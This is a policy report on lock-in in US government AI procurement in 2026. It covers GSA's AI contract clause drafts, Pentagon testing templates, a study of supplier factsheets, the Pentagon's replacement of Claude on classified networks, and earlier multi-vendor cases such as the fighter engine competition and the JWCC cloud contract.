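GSA had circulated an early draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It published the fuller March draft as an addition to its schedule contracts. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3. GSA released a revised draft on June 17 and announced the final version on September 28.

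| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data, except for incidental uses and common commercial products | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| **Supplier's limits on use** | License for any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | Narrower license; the clause overrides conflicting supplier policies | The clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service |
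| **Neutrality** | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | Keeps the neutrality principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective; most of the neutrality wording is gone |
| **Suspension** | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| **Exit costs** | Supplier pays reasonable shutdown costs if the agency terminates over the two principles | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order after a termination for cause |

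The March draft went furthest in limiting suppliers' control over how their systems are used. Its license resembled the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth had ordered for Pentagon contracts in January. The draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it did not require suppliers to retrain their models.

The draft might have encouraged suppliers to train limits into their models, where agencies would find them harder to inspect. For example, if an agency legally asked for profiles of protest organizers, the supplier would have had to turn off a separate filter that blocked the request under its usage policy, but it could probably have left in place a refusal that came from the model's training.

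PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in the June draft (PSC 2026). Will does not mention a ban on refusals in her account of the October clause, which is weak evidence that GSA dropped the ban. But the final clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley 2026), a law firm alert. A supplier therefore can't rely on its published usage policy where it conflicts with the clause.

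#### Testing and changes to the model

GSA kept the government's right to test. In both the March and October versions, agencies may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose. The March draft specified that agencies could test the version their staff used at any time, and that suppliers had to provide the tools. FEMA could not require the vendor of the planning tool to test it after the contract was awarded, but with a term like this it could at least have run its own tests.

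The March draft also let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. A supplier cannot train a model on questions it has never seen, so secrecy makes a good score more trustworthy. But a supplier that fails may not learn why, and outside researchers cannot check whether a test of political bias is itself biased.

Both versions gave suppliers seven days to report a change that makes a model more biased or weakens its safety guardrails. In October, GSA limited this to a "material change that materially increases" bias or weakens the safeguards. A supplier could loosen a filter on June 1 and tell the agency on June 8. The agency could then test the new version or stop using it, but its staff would already have used it for a week.

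The March draft would give agencies more warning before a supplier replaced a model. Suppliers would have to make a reasonable effort to provide access to a new major version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before withdrawing the old model. An agency could use that time to run the same questions through both versions.

#### Leaving a supplier

The March draft had strong terms against lock-in. It would have required suppliers to let agencies export their data, including conversations, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, in open formats that another system could use to reconstruct the relationships between records. It also would have barred suppliers from using proprietary formats that made customers dependent on them. Staff who switched systems might still have to rewrite instructions that worked well with one model, but they would keep their saved work. Will does not list portability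 among the terms that GSA changed after the summer comments.

In individual orders, however, an agency and a supplier could have agreed to change the March draft's terms on portability, licensing and notice of weakened safeguards, but not those on neutrality and government testing. So an agency in a hurry could have given up its protection against lock-in more easily than the neutrality rules.

The cap on exit costs is least useful for the cheapest orders. If an agency cancels a $2 million order because the supplier broke the contract, and spends $800,000 shutting the system down, it can recover no more than $500,000. Taken literally, the cap on a $1 order like those for ChatGPT in 2025 would be 25 cents. The cap applies only after a termination for cause, so it doesn't help an agency that leaves because it has found a better model.

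### Who asked for the changes

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gives the most detailed view of what suppliers wanted. The coalition represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government. Many of its members build products on other companies' models and objected to taking responsibility for things only the model's developer could control. For example, they could not guarantee that a model was neutral or make its developer reveal how it worked.

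GSA granted several of the coalition's requests. It excluded AI tools that contractors use only internally, such as a consultant's drafting assistant, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also extended the protection for a supplier's own material to content developed independently of the contract, including after the contract begins. The June draft had protected only material that already existed.

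*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA removed most of the neutrality wording and exempted fully open models, which have public code and training data, from foreign-control requirements that a main contractor would otherwise pass down. The exemption did not cover models with public weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) but private training data.

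Nvidia had argued that a company's duties should depend on whether it handles government data, not on whether it made the model. In October, GSA limited the duties passed down from contractors to only those subcontractors that handle such data. Tillipman had suggested a way to identify records that reveal how the government works, and GSA adopted a similar definition.

GSA refused some important requests from the coalition. The coalition wanted to exclude AI features in commercial products, but the October clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It also wanted protection from liability when a model developer would not cooperate, but main contractors remain responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

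A request may not have caused the change that matches it, because other commenters or GSA's own lawyers may have raised the same point. But it is fairly clear that, apart from neutrality, suppliers mostly bargained over ownership, cost and responsibility. None of these requests would have added a safety test.

### What a class deviation is

An agency usually changes its purchasing regulations by publishing a proposal, considering public comments and issuing a final rule. A class deviation lets it use different text for a whole category of contracts before finishing that process. GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, approved a series of class deviations in January 2026. His memo, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, keeps each one in effect until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation. GSA added the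 AI clause to this series in the fall. It plans a formal rulemaking but has not announced dates.

GSA could therefore withdraw the clause for future contracts with another memo. It has more freedom here than agencies generally have with the FAR, because the AI clause changes only GSA's own regulation. Deviations from the FAR for a whole class of contracts usually need approval from the council that oversees the FAR, according to the Department of Commerce (2025).

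Existing contracts would take longer to change. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on October 19, while contracting officers can decide whether to add it to contracts they have already signed. GSA also planned to include it in a November update of its schedule contracts. If GSA withdrew the clause, contracts that already included it would keep it until the parties amended them. Most suppliers would presumably agree to drop duties they found burdensome, so the delay would come mainly from paperwork.

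Formal rulemaking would make the clause harder to remove. A later administration would generally need another public process to repeal it, and opponents could challenge the reasons for the repeal in court. This would still not be lock-in in the sense used here, because the obstacle would be a legal procedure rather than a cost created by the purchase.

### The Pentagon's templates

The neutrality wording has lasted longer at the Pentagon. On October 20, 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders three templates for applying the 2025 order and M-26-04.

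The templates follow the stages of a purchase. An office that needs an LLM uses one to choose which transparency requirements suit the job. Another provides text for the solicitation, so bidders know which documents to submit. The last provides wording for the contract, which gives the Pentagon a stronger basis for enforcement than a supplier's general description of its product.

Harper reports that offices can adapt the text to the risk of each purchase, although compliance with the order and memo is mandatory. This makes sense because an email assistant needs less scrutiny than a system that helps choose targets. But two offices buying the same model could ask for different evidence, and they might not be able to compare their results.

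Hegseth's January memo and the October templates both increase the Pentagon's control over models. The memo bars suppliers from adding their own limits on lawful use, and the templates require evidence that suppliers' models follow the government's principles on truth and neutrality. Contract writers can now copy the neutrality text instead of drafting it, which could keep it in use for years, especially if no one prepares text for other safety tests that is as easy to copy.

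### What the rules measure and leave out

The federal rules call for more evidence about truthfulness, political bias and data security than about other kinds of safety. The table combines GSA's March and October terms with the requirements of the 2025 order.

| Property | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| **Factual accuracy** | Suppliers must make reasonable efforts, and agencies may test |
| **Political bias** | Agencies must seek evidence of neutrality and may test |
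| **Data security and privacy** | GSA's March draft required access logs, privacy controls and security-incident reports |
| **Strength of safety guardrails** | Suppliers must give notice when guardrails weaken, but there is no minimum standard |
| **Help with chemical, biological or cyber weapons** | No specific test |
| **Resistance to users who try to bypass safeguards** | No specific test |
| **Whether an AI agent exceeds its instructions or hides its actions** | No specific test, though the March draft required summaries of its steps |

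The clause allows an agency to examine any of these under "safety" but does not require it to. GSA's March draft also did not restore OMB's 2024 requirement that suppliers share their red-team results.

The notice about weaker guardrails covers only changes. If a supplier sells a model with poor safeguards and never alters them, it has nothing to report. But a supplier that slightly relaxes one of its strong safeguards may have to notify every agency, even if its model is still much safer than the first supplier's.

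The March draft's rules on incident reports had a similar gap. They used a federal information-security law's definition of an incident, which covers threats to information and computer systems, such as the theft of a database. That definition probably would not cover a model giving an employee dangerous medical advice, although the government had a separate channel for reporting such concerns to the supplier.

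A defender of these rules could say that most office chatbots do not need a biological-weapons test and that large AI developers already publish safety evaluations. This is a fair reason to match tests to the purchase. The argument is weaker when an agency lets a general-purpose model act on its own, or when an integrator supplies a model whose developer has published little about its safety.

### The factsheet study

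Documents can fill some of these gaps only if they contain useful information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form that suppliers complete for US state and local governments. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, the network whose model contract terms some cities borrow, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance.

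The researchers collected 39 completed factsheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers scored each factsheet from 1 to 3 for how much information it contained and resolved disagreements through discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one, and the other seven gave substantive answers. One supplier wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but didn't identify them. Twenty-one factsheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

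The numbers that suppliers did provide could be hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". At that rate, a city chatbot answering 10,000 questions a month would get 1,000 wrong, but the city would not know whether those questions were about park hours or eviction deadlines, or whether the supplier's test resembled residents' questions. None of the suppliers reported results on a public dataset, so cities could not easily repeat a test or compare products.

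Suppliers had little reason to publicize their weaknesses. The coalition posts many completed forms in a searchable registry, and one supplier told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its product. Some officials also preferred to hear what a system could do for them rather than technical details. The coalition's review mainly checks that forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate.

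Federal agencies might do better because a federal contract can require information and keep it confidential, whereas the factsheets were voluntary and mostly public. Most of the suppliers interviewed had 50 employees or fewer, and a small company that uses another firm's model may not know how that firm trained it. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition, whose members may be unusually interested in AI oversight.

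Even so, the study is good evidence that a completed form should not count as a safety test. The scores measured how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true, so a factsheet with top marks could still be wrong. Kuehnert and colleagues found the forms more useful for starting a conversation. For example, when a supplier wrote that it controlled bias through "a mandatory human review process", a city could ask who did the reviewing and what they checked. The city could then test the product itself or hire someone to do so.

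### The European alternative

European public buyers can draw more directly on legislation. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices, and the EU's model contract clauses turn the Act's requirements into terms that public bodies can choose to use. The clauses for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, and a lighter version is available for other systems.

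How much scrutiny a system gets depends mainly on what it will do. A tool that helps decide who receives benefits needs more evidence than one that drafts routine emails. GSA's clause applies many of the same terms to both and leaves the agency to decide whether to test further.

If a European buyer drops a model clause, the AI Act still applies to the supplier, but if an American agency drops a testing term from its contract, the supplier may no longer have any duty to support the test. European buyers still rely heavily on documents from suppliers, so they face some of the same problems as the cities that used factsheets.

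### Whether an early test becomes the lasting one

GSA and the White House could have emphasized other tests, which satisfies the first condition for lock-in. It is less clear whether these tests will become hard to replace. Suppliers may build software that lets agencies run a specific set of questions automatically, and agencies may collect several years of scores from it. A new test would then require software changes and make comparisons with older models harder. An agency could reduce these problems by running both tests for a while.

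So far, federal AI testing rules have changed quickly. OMB dropped its requirement for suppliers' red-team results in 2025, and GSA removed most of its neutrality wording within seven months of the March draft. The computer-security evaluations that replaced the Orange Book lasted much longer after officials began to doubt them, but evaluators, companies and international agreements supported them. AI testing could develop similar support if agencies keep asking for the same evidence.

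The factsheet may last simply because many suppliers already have answers they can reuse. They generally have to complete one before they can join the GovAI Coalition or sell to its members. If the coalition adopted a better form, suppliers would have to start again, but answering 23 questions is much less work than rebuilding a product, and the coalition could probably persuade them to do it.

GSA's formal rulemaking will provide better evidence about lock-in. If commenters propose a test that GSA agrees is more useful, but GSA keeps the old one because suppliers' software works only with that version, that would be a strong sign of lock-in. If GSA keeps the old test because officials still prefer it, that would suggest a policy choice instead.

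A future president could also revoke the 2025 order. If agencies were still testing for ideological neutrality two years after that, researchers would need to find out why. Officials might value the results, or they might have left an old template unchanged, and neither reason would show that switching was expensive.

Private companies could benefit from parts of the clause, and may adopt them, even if the government later drops it. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice of model changes, access to the new model and a chance to test it. This one blog post does not show that companies are doing so.

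Researchers would also need to look at how agencies use the test results. FedRAMP kept its written security standard while approving a Microsoft product that its own reviewers distrusted. Agencies could likewise run an AI test every year but never reject a model their staff already depended on.

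## 2026: Replacing Claude on classified military networks

An agency's dependence on a supplier is easiest to judge when it is ordered to stop using that supplier, as Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to do with Anthropic on February 27, 2026. He allowed six months for Anthropic to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to run on classified military networks, and US forces were soon relying on it in the war with Iran.

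Officials had expected replacing Claude to be difficult. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (February 15, 2026) quoted an administration official who said the company would need "an orderly replacement". The next day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who said it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

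### A deadline that moved by a month

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sent the detailed order on March 6. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors got the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work. Offices needed Davies's approval to keep Claude longer, and Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that she reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" in which a critical mission had no workable alternative.

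The deadline then slipped. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that it was August 27 in Hegseth's announcement, September 2 in Davies's first memo, and September 29 in her second, issued on April 2. The memos were almost identical, but the second left out the claim that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply chain risk. Judge Lin had suspended Hegseth's measures a week earlier, which probably explains the omission, although the Pentagon did not comment.

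Passing the order down to contractors took much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on July 9, after 98 days, though some had heard earlier. It told them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Even listing the uses could be difficult, because a contractor may not know that a program it uses relies on Claude through another firm's software.

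### Early resistance from users

In March, Pentagon staff and contractors said that replacing Claude would be slow and disruptive. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Maven used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and one official said staff were already doing some of this work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On March 17, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month to start moving the products in use against Iran.

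These accounts are good evidence that leaving Claude would be expensive, but weaker evidence of how long it had to take, because some staff were delaying on purpose. Many thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Anyone who expects the old tool to come back has little reason to rebuild work on a new one. Delays made for these reasons could easily look like a high switching cost to an outside observer.

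### The 90 percent figure

On September 10, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved "about 90%" of its classified AI workloads off Anthropic, and that the rest were due to move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

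If so, Maven's move away from Claude was quick. On May 25, The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) still described the platform as heavily reliant on Claude. If "months ago" means at least two months before Michael spoke, the change came roughly three to four and a half months after the order. Saunders's estimate would have put the change in 2027.

The 90 percent figure is harder to interpret because Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) describes it as a share of the "classified AI workload", which could mean questions asked, people using the tools, or systems converted. If Maven handled 85 of every 100 questions that staff put to Claude on classified networks, moving that one platform would account for nearly all the progress, even if dozens of smaller systems had not moved.

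The last tenth may also have been the slowest. *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, an article on the Russian business news site BFM.ru, gave the same figure on August 26, two weeks before Michael did. Its figure was for products removed, so the two figures may not measure the same thing, and both are probably rounded.

The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it finished replacing Claude. On September 25, four days before the deadline, the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Had the Pentagon lost, a judge might have made agencies undo much of their work. A month after the ruling, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military might still depend on Anthropic's technology.

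The reports they cite on the struggle to remove Claude date from March, before Maven moved, which makes them weak evidence against Michael's figure. Michael had helped lead the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the move as a success. But his statement about Maven is fairly credible, because it was specific and many of the platform's users could have contradicted it.

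Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, though he gave no scores. In March, one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, but staff were using older models then.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot site, and blamed its missing features. It had no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox, and a better model would not fix either problem.

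### Where the switching cost came from

Installing a different model was probably the easiest part. A source close to Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it is "simple to swap out the models". Most of the work involved what people had built around Claude or learned about using it.

| Part | What the Pentagon had to redo | Evidence of its size |
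|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Buy and install another model | Simple, according to the source close to Palantir |
| **Prompts and agents** | Rewrite instructions and automated tasks that suited Claude | Developers expected to lose their agents |
| **Links to the platform** | Reconnect Maven's workflows to a new model | A source expected Palantir to rebuild parts of its software |
| **Repeated testing** | Compare the candidates on military tasks | Trials began in March and were still running in late May |
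| **Security authorization** | Approve the new models for classified networks | Estimates ran from "months" to 18 months |
| **Staff habits** | Learn where a new model tends to fail | Nobody gave a figure |

Claude's limited role made some of the replacement work easier. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting freely. Claude had no direct connection to weapons. Replacing a model that took actions on its own would have meant retesting those actions too.

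Kahn also expected security approval to be slow, since even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The replacements seem to have been approved faster than the Pentagon's reputation suggests. One likely reason is that Maven stayed in place, so reviewers were approving a new model inside software already running on classified networks. Saunders's longer estimate was for replacing a system. CDAO, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, lists Maven among several platforms that let staff use models where their data already is. Reviewers may have been able to reuse part of the platform's approval, much as civilian agencies do when they add a model to an authorized cloud.

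Pressure from senior leaders may be another reason. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks. Officials then had less than five months to get the replacements working. They could have met the deadline by assigning more reviewers or by checking less, and the Pentagon has not published enough to show which they did.

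### How well prompts carry over

The Pentagon began testing alternatives three days after Hegseth's announcement. It recruited 25 heavy users of its existing AI tools from five regional commands to try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results when they adjusted their prompts for each model. An official described the tests to Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star. The official declined to share scores but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

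Prompts therefore do not carry over unchanged, but the test does not show how much performance an agency loses by moving them. To measure that, the agency has to test the old model with its existing prompts, then the new model with both those prompts and rewritten ones. In a hypothetical example, Claude answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly with the prompts staff wrote for it. A new model answers 150 correctly with the same prompts and 176 after staff rewrite them, so rewriting recovers 26 of the 30 lost answers. If the agency had tested only the old prompts, it would have blamed the new model for a problem that staff could mostly fix in a few weeks.

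An equal score can still hide a safety problem. If both models answer 180 of 200 questions correctly but fail on different ones, the new model makes 20 mistakes that staff have no experience of catching, and staff may keep checking for Claude's mistakes instead. Kahn worries about this early period because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which researchers call automation bias.

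The official said the power users were looking for the models that best supported military operations. Their opinions are useful for that but are a poor measure of rare, serious errors. If a model misreads one intelligence report in 500, most of the 25 users might never notice during a trial. The official also said users had objected less than expected to trying other models, which suggests habit was a smaller obstacle than the March interviews implied. But the Pentagon had chosen experienced users, who probably adapt faster than most of their colleagues.

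### What leaving might cost an agency

The Pentagon does not seem to have published the cost of its move. The example below uses an imaginary agency and invented numbers. The agency has 2,000 staff who use one AI model through a platform that will stay in place. They depend on 40 automated workflows, and an hour of anyone's time costs $100.

| Part | Invented assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Three months of paying both suppliers, at $200 per user a year | $100,000 |
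| **Prompts and agents** | 60 hours to rewrite each workflow | $240,000 |
| **Links to the platform** | 300 hours in total | $30,000 |
| **Repeated testing** | 40 hours for each workflow | $160,000 |
| **Security authorization** | 1,500 hours in total | $150,000 |
| **Staff habits** | 10 hours of training and slower work per person | $2,000,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,680,000** |

Staff time makes up about three-quarters of the total cost of the move, and it would still be more than half as long as each person loses more than 3.4 hours. The move costs $1,340 per user, so even if a rival offered its model free, the agency would need more than six years of saved subscriptions to break even. Much of the cost would never appear on an invoice, because it comes from thousands of employees working a little more slowly for a while.

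With 200 users instead of 2,000, the total falls to $790,000, half of it for rewriting and testing the workflows. For a small office with many custom tools, prompts are a bigger concern than training. If the agency also had to replace the platform, with 500 hours per workflow for new links and 6,000 hours for security approval, the total for 2,000 users would rise to $5.1 million.

A gap between the old model and the new one could cost more than any of this. Suppose the agency has to turn off the old model nine months before reviewers approve the new one, and AI had been saving each of the 2,000 users an hour a week. Over 39 weeks, they would lose time worth $7.8 million, almost three times the cost of the move. The Pentagon's phase-out period spared it much of this loss, although the staff who went back to Excel lost some time. An agency that wants to be free to leave a supplier should secure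 the right to keep using the old model until the new one is ready.

### The platform stayed

The Pentagon replaced its model supplier but kept Palantir as its platform supplier. Palantir still owns the Maven Smart System, and its software now has to work with models from several companies. That should make the next change of model cheaper, because Palantir will already have built the connections, but the Pentagon will still depend on Palantir to make the change. The move away from Claude is not evidence that the Pentagon could leave Palantir, since it did not try.

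Anthropic's two bans applied only to Claude, so they stopped applying when the Pentagon replaced it. The Pentagon sought "any lawful use" terms from the new suppliers, though OpenAI kept some safeguards. In September, Michael still insisted on using software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal. A safety norm that exists only in one supplier's terms can disappear when the buyer changes suppliers, even if the platform and its users stay the same.

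Claude meets the first two conditions for lock-in reasonably well. The Pentagon could have brought a second model onto its classified networks earlier, and Michael called relying on one a mistake. Leaving was also expensive. The third condition held only for a while. Claude remained in Maven for about three months or more after Hegseth wanted it gone, but the Pentagon then replaced it, so this was a fairly weak form of lock-in. Any office that missed the September deadline would be a stronger example, especially if it had asked for an exemption because it had no alternative.

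### How far the case applies to other agencies

An ordinary agency might not have managed this switch. The defense secretary ordered it himself, and one official told Air Force Times that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Seven companies were willing to supply classified networks, and the Pentagon could spend far more on the move than most agencies. The head of a small agency would seldom make replacing a chatbot a priority, and the agency's supplier would have less reason to help. If a small agency kept a product it disliked, the Pentagon's success would not prove that the agency could easily have switched.

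But the Pentagon's task was also unusually hard. It had to replace a model on classified networks during a war, inside a system that helps select targets. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters has fewer workflows to rebuild, a simpler security review, and fewer people to retrain. The Pentagon's experience is therefore better evidence that an organization with determined leaders can replace a model than of how hard it would be elsewhere.

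Civilian agencies might have been a fairer comparison, because President Trump told them on the same day to stop using Anthropic's products. By late May, however, some parts of the government were using its models again. In September, Michael said he was glad the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government". The federal technology chief who had planned to delay in the hope of a settlement may have saved the agency the cost of switching away and back.

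## 1984 to 2026: What multi-vendor requirements preserved

After the break with Anthropic, Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake. The usual remedy is a multi-vendor requirement, a rule that a buyer must keep two or more suppliers able to do the work. The US Air Force took this approach with fighter engines in 1984, and the Pentagon later did the same with cloud services and chatbots. But a buyer with several companies under contract may still be unable to move work between them, because each may hold a share that the others cannot take over.

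### Two engines for the same fighters

In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. When the Navy canceled its order for a version of the engine, the Air Force had to renegotiate and pay $522 million more, according to a history in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. The engine, the F100, also wore out quickly and could stall in a way that forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight. The Air Force and Pratt & Whitney could not agree on who should pay to fix these problems.

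After losing the engine competitions for three fighters in a row, General Electric (GE) built a demonstration engine with its own money in 1975, hoping to get back into the market. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm, 1993), a report for the research organization RAND, describes how the Air Force began funding GE's engine in 1979, partly as a threat it could use against Pratt & Whitney. The Air Force also paid for a smaller effort to improve Pratt & Whitney's F100.

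In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE for F-16s and 40 from Pratt & Whitney for F-15s. Pratt & Whitney nearly got nothing, because its price rose steeply for anything less than the whole order. The Air Force gave it a share anyway to keep the competition going. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the order cost more than giving either company the whole order would have. The Air Force expected to recover the difference through later savings and more responsive suppliers.

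The Air Force bought only one year's engines at a time, so the companies had to keep competing. GE won the larger share for the first three years. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force* gives the running total in 1986 as 517 engines for GE and 358 for Pratt & Whitney. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders* reported that Pratt & Whitney had taken the lead with 55 percent. Both companies had offered lower prices and better warranties.

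The Air Force could therefore move work between the two suppliers. The F-16 could use either company's engine, so neither stayed the aircraft's only engine supplier for long. But the Air Force was moving new orders, while the engines it had already bought stayed in service. An agency can likewise move new AI projects between suppliers, but moving a system that already holds years of records is much harder.

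The evidence on price is mixed. In 1986 the Air Force expected competition to save more than $4 billion over 20 years, or about 20 percent, leaving a total cost of $16 billion. But this was the Air Force's own forecast, and nobody could observe what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival.

The improvement in reliability is clearer. A 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine shows the minimum interval between overhauls of an engine's hottest parts rising from 1,800 to 4,000 cycles, a measure of wear. Pilots could also use the throttle without the earlier restrictions. Competition probably explains only part of this improvement. Camm also points to an experienced Air Force engine office, carefully written contracts, and designs that needed only modest changes to existing engines. Participants told him the companies would have built the same engines without the warranties. They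 thought the warranties helped mainly by making each company reveal how well it expected its engine to perform.

Keeping two suppliers can also cost more than it saves. In 1996 Congress ordered a second engine for the F-35 fighter to stop Pratt & Whitney from gaining another monopoly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) reports three estimates of how much competition would have to save to cover the cost of the second engine: about 12 percent according to GAO, 25 percent according to the Pentagon's cost analysts, and 40 percent according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. The 20 percent that the Air Force had forecast in 1986 would have been enough only by GAO's estimate. Opponents argued that two smaller production runs would each cost more per engine and that the military would need two sets of spare parts. The Pentagon canceled the second engine in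 2011.

### From one cloud supplier to four

The Pentagon originally wanted one company for its main cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), which was worth up to $10 billion. When Oracle challenged that plan, the Pentagon answered that competitions for individual orders would force it to connect cloud services from rival vendors and create much greater security risks, according to a legal summary by PubKGroup. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon abandoned the contract in July 2021.

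The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a $9 billion contract awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. It guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. To earn more, the companies had to win orders. The first orders, in March 2023, gave each company up to $3.8 million, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*.

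The four companies were supposed to compete for each order unless only one could do the work. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the contract, soon used that exception. Perez's *DoD Offers Insight Into Initial JWCC Task Orders* describes four early orders without competition, two for Amazon and two for Microsoft. One was for a messaging system that needed data centers in several regions approved for secret information, and only Microsoft had them. This was a reasonable ground for choosing Microsoft, but it also meant the other three could not have taken over the work.

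By 2025 the Pentagon had placed $2.7 billion in orders. MeriTalk reports that about half the value was for unclassified work, but the official who gave the figures did not break them down by supplier. *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, a page on the contract data aggregator Sweetspot, lists 190 orders and $743.9 million in committed funds, also without a breakdown by supplier. So the public figures don't show whether one company got most of the work, or how many orders had more than one serious bidder.

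Some evidence suggests that each company holds a captive share. In June 2026 the Navy gave each of the four one large order covering all of its existing use of that company's cloud. ExecutiveBiz's *Navy’s Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* reports that the Navy expected faster purchases and bigger volume discounts. These are real benefits, but a volume discount also gives the Navy a reason to keep work where it is, much as Pratt & Whitney's pricing gave the Air Force a reason not to split its order. Moving existing systems is also expensive. The Navy told GAO that taking one system off Amazon's cloud would cost about $75 million, roughly the value of the order itself.

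JWCC preserved some choice. An office starting a new project can compare four suppliers without negotiating a new master contract, and a supplier that performs badly on one project may lose the next. JEDI would have made even this limited choice difficult. But there is little public evidence that the military has moved a large working system from one JWCC supplier to another.

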